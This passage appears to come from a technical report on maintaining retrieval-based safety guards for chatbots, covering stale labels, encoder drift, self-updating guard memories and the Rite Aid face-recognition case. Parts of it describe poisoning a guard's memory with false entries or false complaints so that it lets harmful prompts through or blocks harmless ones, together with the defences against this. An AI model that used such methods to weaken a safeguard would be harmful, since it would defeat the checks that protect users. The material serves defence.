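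Suppose the key is "questions about picking locks" and the value is "unsafe". Reviewers have confirmed this value eight times. Then the policy changes, and they start reporting "safe". Zhou and colleagues don't state how many outcomes count as recent, so this example uses the last three.

| Reports of "safe" | s | f | q for "unsafe" | Support in the last three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
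| 0 | 8 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 3/3 | "Unsafe" is active |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 2/3 | "Unsafe" is active |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 1/3 | TEPA revokes "unsafe" |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | "Safe" has q = 4/5 = 0.80 and becomes active |

Here TEPA revokes the entry because of the test of recent outcomes. With q alone, it would need 21 conflicting reports, because q must fall below 0.3 and is still exactly 0.3 (9/30) after 20. The more often an entry has been right, the longer q takes to fall. But a short recent window also makes it easy to revoke a good entry by mistake. If one report in 20 is wrong, any three in a row have about a 0.7% chance of including at least two wrong ones, so an entry that receives several hundred reports will probably be revoked at some point.

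Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on simulated tasks in which the right software tool for a job changed without warning. These tests resemble a classifier more than the others do, because each entry links a kind of input to a correct choice and no language model interprets it. After the change, a system that kept every entry succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, while one with no memory succeeded in 30.9%. TEPA succeeded in 95.0%, and most of its errors came just after the change, before enough contrary evidence had built up. Without revocation, TEPA's success rate fell to 21.1%.

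When the new facts were stated outright, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89.0%. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also tried out each new entry before activating it did no better overall than a system with no memory. Counting is therefore most useful when a system has to infer a change from its mistakes.

TEPA also depends on assigning evidence to the right key. When 20% of the keys were wrong, its success rate on the simulated tasks fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. On a much longer collection of facts, TEPA got none of the questions right, while a system that kept everything got 35% right.

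A guard's evidence would also be one-sided. Users complain when the guard blocks a harmless prompt, but an attacker whose prompt gets through has no reason to report it. Complaints would therefore build up against correct "unsafe" entries but not against wrong "safe" ones, and someone could deliberately send false complaints. The company should instead count reviewers' decisions on a random sample of both blocked and allowed prompts.

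### Rite Aid's face-matching database

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid kept using stored examples despite strong evidence against them. It used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020, according to an announcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The system compared customers' faces with stored images of people whom Rite Aid suspected of shoplifting or other offences. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

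The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the enrolled images indefinitely. The database held images of at least tens of thousands of people, many of them blurry or badly lit. One image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days, an example the FTC also used in its guidance for businesses.

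The complaint describes several entries that stayed active after many false matches. Employees in the Bronx added an image in May 2020 that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. An image from Norfolk, Virginia, stayed active although employees had reported more than 100 bad matches. Under TEPA's formula, an entry with 100 conflicts would need at least 43 confirmed matches to keep q above 0.3.

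Counting could not have worked properly at Rite Aid, because employees left about two thirds of all alerts unresolved between December 2019 and July 2020. The FTC alleged that false matches led employees to follow, search and expel customers, and that in one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. It blamed poor images, a lack of testing and weak oversight, so most of these entries were probably bad from the start rather than stale. The case is still relevant to maintenance because Rite Aid failed to remove them.

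VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reported that Rite Aid said it "fundamentally disagree[d]" with the allegations about face recognition. The company settled without admitting or denying them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and requires it to delete the images and any models derived from them.

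If Rite Aid later uses a biometric surveillance system on customers, the order also requires it to check at least once a month for stored samples that have been associated with two or more inaccurate results, fall below written quality standards, have passed their retention limit or were added without a reasonable basis, and to remove them.

Removing an example after two errors is sensible when each error may lead to a false accusation. In a guard, this rule would have the same weakness as memory pruning's count of wrong decisions. For example, a correctly labelled attack that influences 1,000 decisions a month and contributes to an error in 1% of them would reach the two-error limit within days.

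### Maintenance rules for a guard

The company can prepare for most of these problems when it stores an example. Each entry should include the policy rule behind its label, any condition the label depends on, the date of the last check and a status of active, invalid or undecided. When a rule changes, the company can find every entry whose label needs checking.

Some contradictions will still get through, so the company should regularly search for pairs of close neighbours with opposite labels. A reviewer can decide whether one entry is stale, one was always wrong, or both need a condition saying when they apply. Many pairs will consist of an attack and a harmless look-alike, and both examples should stay. Reviewers should record which pairs they have approved so that they don't have to judge them again every month.

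If there are too many entries to check, reviewers should start with those that affect the most decisions. A stale example that hasn't been among any query's five nearest neighbours for a year has done no harm in that time, while one used in decisions every day may have caused hundreds of errors.

The regression set needs the same care because its labels also become outdated. If it still labels lock-picking questions "unsafe", the release test will count every corrected answer as a new error, and the company may reject the edit that fixed them.

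## Replacing the encoder while keeping the memory

The company may want a better encoder even when every stored label is correct and current. Its present encoder places the request for a fake bank message among harmless requests for scenes in novels, and a newer one might separate them. But the old encoder computed all the embeddings in the memory. If the company starts sending queries through the new encoder without recomputing the stored embeddings, the query embeddings can no longer be properly compared with them, a problem called embedding drift.

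### Why old and new embeddings don't mix

A search depends on how far apart inputs lie in the embedding space, and the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Two encoders can arrange inputs in much the same way but in different orientations.

Suppose each embedding is a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so that an angle describes it fully. The old encoder puts a harmful query at 50°, a stored unsafe prompt at 42° and a stored safe prompt at 60°, so the unsafe prompt is nearer, at 8° rather than 10°. The new encoder rotates every embedding by 3°. If the stored embeddings still come from the old encoder, the query moves to 53°, which is 11° from the unsafe prompt and 7° from the safe one. Its nearest neighbour is now safe, although no label has changed. Re-embedding the stored prompts with the new encoder would move them to 45° and 63° and restore the original distances.

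Separately trained encoders differ by far more than 3°. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two face-recognition encoders, the newer one on twice as many people. In a search test on the old encoder's stored embeddings, queries from the old encoder scored 59.34% and queries from the new one scored 0.0%. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that even two versions of one encoder can't share a database.

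An operator can also change the encoder by accident. In kNN-LM and GRACE, the embeddings come from inside the main model, so any update to that model also changes the encoder. Some guards similarly use the chatbot's internal activations, and two studies from 2026 tested how updating the chatbot affects them.

### Simulated drift

Both studies used a small trained classifier instead of a memory. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score.

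In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen language models. They used 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic, and kept 2,000 for testing. They then artificially altered the test embeddings without changing the classifiers. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

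AUC started at 85% to 90%. Noise of size σ = 0.01 lowered it by less than 5%, but at σ = 0.028 AUC fell to 49.75%. The decline was hard to detect from confidence scores, because the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

The drift was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, but their formula for random noise applies σ to each of the embedding's 896 numbers separately, so the added noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. The embedding has length 1 and the noise is nearly at right angles to it, so the embedding turns by about 31°. By the same calculation, the classifier tolerated a turn of about 17° with little loss.

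They also report a collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. That result is puzzling, because adding the same vector shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should leave AUC almost unchanged. They acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift. The model trained to follow instructions had slightly worse results, but it was also larger than the other model, so the training may not be the reason.

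### Real model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested 16 updates that developers had released for models of up to 9 billion weights. For each update, they trained a classifier on the older model's activations for 4,000 prompts and set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to the newer model without changing the classifier or the threshold. They tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts and the rest on one, for 18 tests in all.

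The rate of false alarms at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. These four cases show the range:

| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to instruction-following | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
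| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the share of harmless prompts the guard flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures because it is an average over many random splits of the prompts.) In the last case, the guard lost half its detections.

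A threshold can fail this badly while AUC stays the same because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3 of those standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold, but harmful prompts still outrank harmless ones as often as before.

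Shire and Kim compared several ways to detect the problem across many layers of the models. A check based on AUC caught 1.9% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and one based on the classifier's confidence caught 47.9%. A check that estimated the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% and correctly passed 89.8% of the other cases. Comparing the two models' activations directly was unreliable. For the Llama update, a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet false alarms tripled.

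To repair the guard, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the resulting scores. This brought false alarms back to within 2% of the target rate in all nine tests in the first group, but the apparent gain in detection disappeared. In the first Mistral case, the guard then caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

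The results don't show which kinds of update are safest. Eight of the first nine tests went wrong, compared with three of the second nine, but the groups differed in both the type of update and the prompt format.

### What applies to a searchable memory

The problem with fixed thresholds should affect any memory that uses a fixed distance, such as SERAC's cut-off, GRACE's radii or the distance beyond which a system reports an unknown animal. A new encoder may place all text closer together or farther apart, so these settings can be wrong even after the operator has re-embedded everything. Rank voting ignores the size of the distances, so there is less to adjust, but its blocking threshold still needs checking because a query may have different neighbours under the new encoder.

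A re-embedded memory need not suffer the same collapse in AUC. If the new encoder only rotates all the embeddings in the same way, the memory returns the same neighbours as before, while a trained classifier fails because its weights are still aligned with the old directions.

A memory may also withstand random noise better when only the queries change. Noise at σ = 0.02 shrinks the query's similarity to every stored example by the same factor, which doesn't affect the ranking, and randomly changes each similarity by about 0.02. A neighbour at 0.96 would stay ahead of one at 0.60 but could swap places with one at 0.95. This follows from the formula, but neither study tested it. It doesn't apply when the new encoder is unrelated to the old one, as in the face-recognition test.

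Confidence is no more reliable with a memory, because five wrong neighbours can all share the same label. Checking for an unusually large distance to the nearest neighbour would be useful for detecting severe drift, but it would have missed the change in the two-number example, where the nearest neighbour was 8° away before the change and 7° away after it.

### Keeping the old encoder

Keeping the old encoder requires no new computation and leaves every earlier edit working, but it forgoes whatever improvement the new encoder would have brought, which may be small. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of encoders on collections of text and code. Upgrading from MiniLM to bge-base raised the share of relevant passages found in the top ten results from 83.4% to 88.1%, but two other upgrades changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

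The old encoder also has to remain available. A provider can withdraw an encoder that a company rents, so it is safer for the company to run its own copy. If the guard has its own encoder, updates to the chatbot don't affect the guard's embeddings.

### Re-embedding every stored input

Re-embedding gives the full benefit of the new encoder, and for most guards it costs almost nothing. "Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?" lists prices of $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens for two of OpenAI's encoders. The company's 10,000 prompts, at 200 tokens each, come to 2 million tokens, so re-embedding them would cost 4 or 26 cents.

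Re-embedding a memory of 100 million prompts of 200 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in total, would cost $400 at $0.02 per million tokens or $2,600 at $0.13. If each embedding has 1,000 four-byte numbers, the new set takes up 400 GB, and the operator has to store both sets until the switch. For an operator with its own hardware, *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) estimates two to four days on one GPU, plus one or two days on a CPU to build the index. A billion items would take three to six GPU-weeks.

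These times are rough estimates. Vejendla gives 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour for a million items in one place and about 100 GPU-hours in another, so an operator should time a sample first.

Usually the operator builds the new index in the background and switches when it is complete. *FastFill* (2023) and other methods let a system use the memory during re-embedding, so it benefits from the new encoder sooner. In one version that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old index picks 25 candidates for each query, and the new encoder re-embeds any it hasn't yet processed and reranks all 25. After m queries on a memory of N items, the expected share re-embedded is at most 1 − (1 − 25/N)^m. With a million items and 6,980 queries, that is 16%, and the measured share was about 15%. In eight tests, the results stayed within about one percentage point of the new encoder's. This delayed each query by 16 to 93 milliseconds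 on one GPU. Zhao and colleagues stress that the method only postpones the work, since the operator can't retire the old index until every item has a new embedding.

Re-embedding requires the original inputs, which may be unavailable because of privacy constraints, storage limits or retention policies (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026, *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*). An operator that discarded the prompts for privacy should first check whether it may keep their embeddings, since attackers can recover some of the text from them. If it may, it can keep the old encoder for those entries or try a mapping between the old and new embedding spaces. It could also write new examples of the same kinds of request and retire the old ones.

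### Training the new encoder to be compatible

Shen and colleagues proposed training the new encoder so that its embeddings work with the old ones. Their old encoder had learned together with a final layer that assigned each embedding to a person. They froze that layer and trained the new encoder on two objectives at once:

loss = L(new layer, new encoder) + λ·L(old layer, new encoder)

Here L measures classification errors, and λ sets the importance of compatibility. The second term is low only if the old layer can classify the new embeddings, so training pulls them towards the regions where the old encoder put images of the same people. Simply penalising the distance between each image's old and new embeddings didn't work, scoring 0.50%.

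| Queries | Stored embeddings | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | Old | 59.34% |
| Compatible encoder | Old | 70.70% |
| Compatible encoder | Re-embedded | 74.40% |
| Unrestricted new encoder | Re-embedded | 76.88% |

The compatible encoder achieved about 65% of the possible improvement without re-embedding anything. Once the memory had been re-embedded, compatibility lowered the score by about 2.5 points, a drop that *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) criticises. The method isn't reliable for every pair of encoders. When the old encoder was trained with a different type of loss, the new one scored 45.46% on the old embeddings, below the old encoder's 54.16%.

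This option requires a full training run, and only operators who train their own encoders can use it. It makes the most sense for operators who have a very large memory and expect to upgrade the encoder repeatedly.

### Mapping new embeddings to old ones

A mapping is a small function that converts the new encoder's embedding of a query into the old encoder's coordinates. In the two-number example, it would subtract 3°. To find a mapping, the operator embeds a sample of inputs with both encoders and puts the new embeddings in a table V and the old ones in a table U. The simplest mapping is the rotation R that minimises ‖VR − U‖², the total squared difference between the tables after V is rotated. A standard matrix calculation finds R directly. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) learns a similar transformation by training.

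Mappings are quick to fit and apply. Vejendla fitted three kinds of mapping on 20,000 pairs in about a minute or less, and they added less than 10 microseconds per query. He reports that they kept about 94% to 99% of the search results a fully re-embedded memory would give. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that a linear mapping matched existing performance in live tests, where replacing embeddings could otherwise take months.

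Zhao and colleagues object that a mapping is worth using only if it beats the old encoder. For the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, a mapping would need 94.7% of the new encoder's score to equal the old encoder, but the best of five kinds reached 64%. Mappings beat the old encoder in only one of 15 encoder pairs, between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and by at most 0.44 percentage points.

Vejendla counted how many of the new encoder's own nearest neighbours the mapped query found, while Zhao and colleagues counted passages that people had judged relevant. Vejendla's baseline is also hard to explain, because he reports that new image queries found 63.5% of the right neighbours with no mapping, although one encoder's embeddings have 512 numbers and the other's have 768. Zhao and colleagues' result is the better guide for text, because they compared the mapping with what the operator already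 has.

For encoders that handle both images and text, Ricci and colleagues found a useful improvement. They embed each query with both encoders, map the new embedding, and take a point between the two. If the old embedding is at 50° and the mapped one at 54°, the midpoint is 52°. The rotation alone beat the old encoder in 45 of 90 tests, and the combination beat it in 85. These are the shares of photographs for which the search returned a correct caption first:

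| Upgrade | Old encoder | Rotation | Combination | Re-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 | 40.6% | 42.9% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| SigLIP 1 to SigLIP 2 | 58.1% | 45.5% | 58.6% | 69.3% |

The combination nearly matched re-embedding in the first case and barely improved on the old encoder in the second. It also requires running both encoders on every query, so the operator can't retire the old one.

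Mapping the new encoder's queries into the old embedding space cannot add a distinction that the stored embeddings lack. If the old encoder gave a harmful prompt and a novelist's request almost the same embedding, their stored embeddings will stay almost the same however good the new encoder is. The company wants a new encoder to separate such prompts, so it should re-embed the stored examples.

### Checks before switching

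A new encoder can change any decision, so the company needs its usual release tests and some extra checks.

1. Record the encoder's version with every embedding, along with any text the system adds before encoding, and block searches across versions. Then encode a few hundred stored prompts again and search for them. Each should find its own entry at distance 0.
2. Test the new encoder on the whole re-embedded memory if possible. When Zhao and colleagues re-embedded only 1% to 25% of a collection, the sample understated the improvement in 100 of 108 trials.
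3. Count the answers that change from right to wrong, as Ricci and colleagues do for searches. Some may be errors that the company had already corrected, because the new encoder may place an added example too far from the query to vote.
4. Choose k and every distance, radius and threshold again. Then measure false alarms on harmless prompts that aren't in the memory. If the target is 1%, a test of 1,000 prompts should produce about ten, and anything from 4 to 17 could be chance.
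5. Recalculate whatever depended on the old neighbours, such as class averages and the reduced weights from soft pruning. Search again for close pairs with opposite labels, since the new encoder will bring different prompts together. Re-embedding doesn't correct stale labels.
6. Until the old index is retired, apply every addition, relabelling and deletion to both memories, so that rolling back to the old encoder doesn't undo them.

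## Controlling who and what may write to the memory

Relabelling one stored prompt made the company's guard block the request for a fake bank message. Anyone with permission to write to the memory could undo that correction in seconds. The weights would stay the same, so a review of the company's training runs would not reveal the change. Write access therefore gives a person much of the power that training access does, but a company may restrict its training code to a few engineers while letting dozens of moderators and several programs write to the memory.

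Programs that can write to the memory need as much attention as people who can. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists external memory among the parts of an AI system that can now change during use. Some guards write new entries after their own mistakes, with no person involved.

### How Membrane writes its own entries

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, built such a guard. Each entry in its memory has conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing a harmless request that resembles it. It also names the attacker's technique, such as persuasion or an assumed role, so the entry can apply to many subjects. For each query, the system retrieves candidate entries, and a small language model discards those that don't apply, then decides whether to block the query.

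Membrane learns from pairs, each with a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart. An update has four steps:

1. The guard judges both prompts. The outcome is a successful attack if the harmful one passes, a wrongful refusal if the harmless one doesn't, and otherwise a correct result.
2. A language model compares the outcome with the retrieved entries and chooses an action. It creates an entry if none covers the case, and deletes one that misled the guard. If an entry covers the case but is too loose or too strict, it updates the entry, tightening the blocking conditions after a successful attack or widening the allowed cases after a wrongful refusal. If an existing entry is already adequate, it does nothing.
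3. A language model writes the new text.
4. Ordinary code checks the format, rejects new entries that nearly duplicate old ones, and enforces a limit of 200 entries. An entry that passes takes effect immediately.

If the request for a fake bank message got through, Membrane might create an entry that blocks requests for a usable fake message, even when they are framed as fiction. If Membrane later refused the novelist's request for a scene in which a clerk spots the fraud, it could update the entry to allow such scenes. These checks cover an entry's form, and nobody confirms that its conditions are right.

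Choi and colleagues first tested a fixed memory that Membrane had built from 80 pairs. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that they disguised in six ways, it let through 0% to 22% of the harmful prompts, depending on the disguise, and refused 3% to 6% of the harmless ones. On AgentHarm, which has harmful tasks for AI agents, a memory built from 32 pairs let through 1% to 53% of the harmful prompts and refused 7% to 14% of the harmless ones. Without the pairing, average refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. The HarmBench figures may overstate how well the guard works, though, because the harmless prompts in that test looked innocent. Three of the researchers rated a sample of them from 1 to 5 for apparent harmfulness, and the average was 1.23.

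The researchers then let the memory change during use. They built it without one type of attack, sent that attack as a stream of new prompts, and had a separate language model judge each outcome. These are four of the twelve results:

| Test | Harmful prompts let through, fixed → updated memory | Harmless prompts refused, fixed → updated memory |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, scrambled text | 15.0% → 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% |
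| HarmBench, repeated refinement | 17.2% → 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% |
| HarmBench, persuasion | 46.6% → 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| AgentHarm, persuasion | 73.9% → 34.5% | 5.1% → 17.0% |

The combined score improved clearly in 11 of the 12 tests, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose in 11. That score weights harmful and harmless prompts equally, and the streams contained equal numbers of each, whereas real traffic is mostly harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, the change in the last row would stop about 39 more attacks and refuse about 1,180 more harmless requests, or about 30 for each extra attack stopped. The streams also supplied a harmless counterpart for every attack, which a deployed guard would have to find or write.

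### Collecting attacks automatically

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, automated the search for material. Their system periodically looks for public datasets of attack prompts and copies in the contents of popular ones. It also summarises new research papers on attacks. A second check screens the chatbot's responses, and when it catches a harmful one, the system stores the prompt that produced it. Using only this feedback and no initial examples, the system improved its detection from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

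Popularity is weak evidence that a dataset's labels are right, and anyone can publish a dataset. The feedback also catches few of the guard's mistakes. Of the attacks that produced harmful responses after the prompt check missed them, the response check caught only 15.9%. Because the system collects attacks but no harmless prompts that resemble them, a wrong entry can only make it stricter.

### How one mistake recruits others

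A classifier that stores its own predictions as examples can store wrong labels and then use them in later predictions. *AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a classifier for images. It labels a new image by a vote of the nearest stored images, weighted by similarity. If its confidence is high enough, it adds the image's embedding to the memory under the predicted label.

Letting a network add new images to its own memory often helps. Across five collections of images unlike the training data, AdaNPC averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for an ordinarily trained network. It did especially well on handwritten digits that were rotated a little further at each stage, because each new image resembled ones it had recently stored. But a mistake can spread in the same way, from a stored image to later ones that resemble it.

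Suppose, with invented numbers, that prompts lie on a line and everything above 5 is harmful. The memory has safe examples at 1, 2 and 3 and unsafe ones at 8, 9 and 10. The three nearest examples have equal votes, and the guard stores every answer. Four harmful prompts arrive in this order:

| Position | Vote of the original examples | Vote with the guard's own answers stored |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | safe, 2–1 | safe, 2–1 |
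| 5.8 | unsafe, 2–1 | safe, 2–1 |
| 6.4 | unsafe, 2–1 | safe, 2–1 |
| 7.0 | unsafe, 3–0 | safe, 2–1 |

With only the original examples, the guard gets just the prompt at 5.2 wrong. Once it stores that mistake, it also gets the next three wrong, including one that the original examples would have blocked unanimously. Deleting the entry at 5.2 afterwards leaves the other three wrong entries in place.

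A confidence threshold helps at first. If the guard stored only unanimous answers, it would not have stored the first mistake. But once several wrong entries lie close together, the guard makes confident errors. With all four stored, a harmful prompt at 5.5 gets a unanimous "safe".

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of feedback in three agents that reuse their past work as examples. One answers questions about health records, one plans a car's path and one classifies attacks on a network.

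| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it does | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that passes a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing, though only slightly for the network classifier, which is the closest of the three to a guard. The strict check did best throughout, but it compared each result with the known correct answer. Human reviewers make mistakes, so their checks would probably help less.

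An automatic check can also lower accuracy when it controls deletion. When the language model judged which old entries had been useful and the system deleted the rest, the network classifier's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deletion based on the strict check raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%.

Another precaution is to store what happened but not the conclusions a model drew from it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that kept the rules they inferred from past tasks with agents that wrote fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it. The agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points. This suggests that a guard should store prompts with reviewers' decisions and treat model-written rules as temporary.

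### How many false examples a vote can withstand

People may deliberately try to add false examples to a guard's memory so that it allows something they want or blocks someone else's harmless requests. This is called data poisoning. One advantage of a voting guard is that its operator can calculate how many false examples a decision can withstand.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved the bound for equal votes. If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer can't change as long as the number of false examples is at most

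e = ⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. (If the margin is even and ties go to the current winner, the vote withstands one more.) Like a relabelled neighbour, a false example narrows the margin by at most 2. The bound holds wherever the false examples lie, and it also covers relabelling and deletion.

The same reasoning gives a figure for rank voting when the neighbours are unanimous. In the worst case, the false examples are the nearest and get the largest weights.

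| Neighbours | Equal votes, 80% to 20% | Equal votes, unanimous | Rank voting, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 4 |
| 95 | 28 | 47 | 10 |

Using more neighbours helps against poisoning, but Jia and colleagues found that it also lowers accuracy when nobody has tampered with the data. It suits common kinds of request best, because if the memory holds only three examples of a rare attack, they would lose a vote among 95 neighbours even without poisoning.

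The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the encoder, and it protects wrong answers as well as right ones. The company can still use it in routine testing, by calculating e for every prompt in its regression set and adding examples around any harmful prompt that the guard blocks by only 3 votes to 2, a margin at which e is 0.

No such bound exists for Membrane, where a language model makes the decision, so Choi and colleagues tested it experimentally. They added false entries at rates of 10% and 20%, through the normal update process or by writing directly to the database. The share of harmful prompts that got through never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% beforehand, probably because the model treats entries as background information and can disregard them. Refusals of harmless prompts rose more, from 10.8% to 15.4% through the normal process and to 32.1% with direct writing. The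 researchers didn't test an attacker who also had the guard's instructions.

To fix this, they multiplied the similarity scores of unvetted entries by 0.1. The false entries then stopped appearing in searches, and refusals returned to about their original level. But Membrane's similarity scale runs from 0 to 1, with unrelated text near 0.5, so an unvetted entry that matched the query perfectly would score 0.1 and rank below almost any vetted one. The penalty in effect disables unvetted entries, including any good ones. It also doesn't apply to entries from the normal update process.

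### Controls and what they cost in time

Every entry should have a named author and a recorded source, such as a complaint number or the version of a public dataset. People should not share logins, because a shared login doesn't identify who wrote an entry. Software can fill in most of this information, so recording it takes a few seconds per entry and doesn't slow down queries. The program that answers queries should be able to read the memory but not write to it.

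A second person should approve any edit that loosens a safeguard. In the company's guard, that means adding a "safe" example, deleting an "unsafe" one, or relabelling one from "unsafe" to "safe". Software can reliably identify these edits in a voting guard with exact search, because adding an "unsafe" example never reduces the weight for "unsafe". Identifying them is harder in Class-RAG, because it retrieves only two unsafe examples and a poor new one can displace a better one. In Membrane, deletions and updates that follow a wrongful refusal would need approval.

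Finding a second reviewer could take minutes during working hours or a whole weekend otherwise. The delay mostly affects users whose harmless requests the guard is blocking. An urgent addition against a new attack can proceed with one approval, but somebody should check it soon afterwards, since false blocking entries did the most damage in Membrane's tests.

Automatic entries should go into quarantine, where the system stores them but doesn't use them in decisions until a person has read them or a shadow run has tested them. This control delays corrections the most. In the earlier invented case, attackers made 500 attempts a day, so the 90 prompts that GuardrailAgent needed would arrive in about four hours. With a one-day quarantine, some 500 attempts would arrive before the first new entry took effect. As a compromise, the system could send prompts similar to a quarantined "unsafe" entry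 to a slower model or a person instead of blocking them automatically. Full review is realistic for a memory as small as Membrane's, since one person spending two minutes on each of the 200 entries could read them all in under seven hours.

The company can also limit how many of a query's neighbours come from one source. Once a source reaches its limit, the search skips its remaining entries. The search then has to fetch a few extra neighbours, but this adds little time. With five equal votes and a limit of one, no single source can overturn a decision that the other sources would make by 4–1 or 5–0. With a limit of two, only a 5–0 decision is safe. The limit shouldn't apply to reviewed entries, because the company's repair used two examples that may well have come from one reviewer. One person can open many accounts, so the company should count all unverified accounts as one source.

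A log should let an operator withdraw everything from one source at once. For a voting guard, a single command can do this by marking the entries invalid. The log also has to keep the old text of any entry that a program overwrites. Membrane, for example, replaces an updated entry in place, so deleting a corrupted one wouldn't bring back the good version.

Withdrawing a source's entries doesn't remove other entries that the system labelled with their help, such as the three left over in the number-line example. To make these traceable, the log should record which neighbours decided the label of each automatic entry. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou keep similar records for agents, retaining the identifiers of the rules an agent retrieved even after deleting the rules. They caution that such a record shows what the agent was given but doesn't prove that it affected the result. A reviewer should therefore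 recheck the entries traced to a withdrawn source before deleting them. If a bad source was active for months, most automatic entries may derive from it, directly or indirectly, and it will be quicker to restore the last version of the memory from before the source became active and add the reviewed entries back.

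## Choosing between changing examples and retraining

The company could also respond to the fake bank message by retraining. It could fine-tune the encoder so that it no longer places requests for phishing messages near harmless requests for scenes in novels, or train a classifier to replace the vote. Changing the stored examples usually takes effect sooner, while careful retraining tends to catch more rewordings of an attack, though both advantages depend heavily on how the company does the work.

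### How long each takes

Chen and colleagues estimate that an edit to Class-RAG's memory takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on indexing speed, while retraining a guard model typically takes several days to weeks. Training itself is a small part of that time, since fine-tuning Class-RAG's classifier took less than 3.5 GPU-hours. Most of the delay must come from collecting prompts, labelling them and comparing versions of the model.

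A careful edit takes some of the same work as retraining. Somebody has to write variants and harmless look-alikes, and a shadow run takes as long for an edited memory as for a retrained guard. An edit is much faster mainly when the company accepts a shorter test, which is reasonable during an attack if the company can roll the edit back.

### Class-RAG against a fine-tuned guard

Chen and colleagues compared Class-RAG with an ordinary guard, made by fine-tuning the same Llama-3-8B model on the same collection of prompts but without retrieved examples. They used two test sets, one similar to the training data and one less similar. These are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

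| Test prompts | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Similar set, undisguised | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similar set, average of plain and disguised | 0.908 | 0.938 |
| Less similar set, undisguised | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Less similar set, average of plain and disguised | 0.915 | 0.920 |

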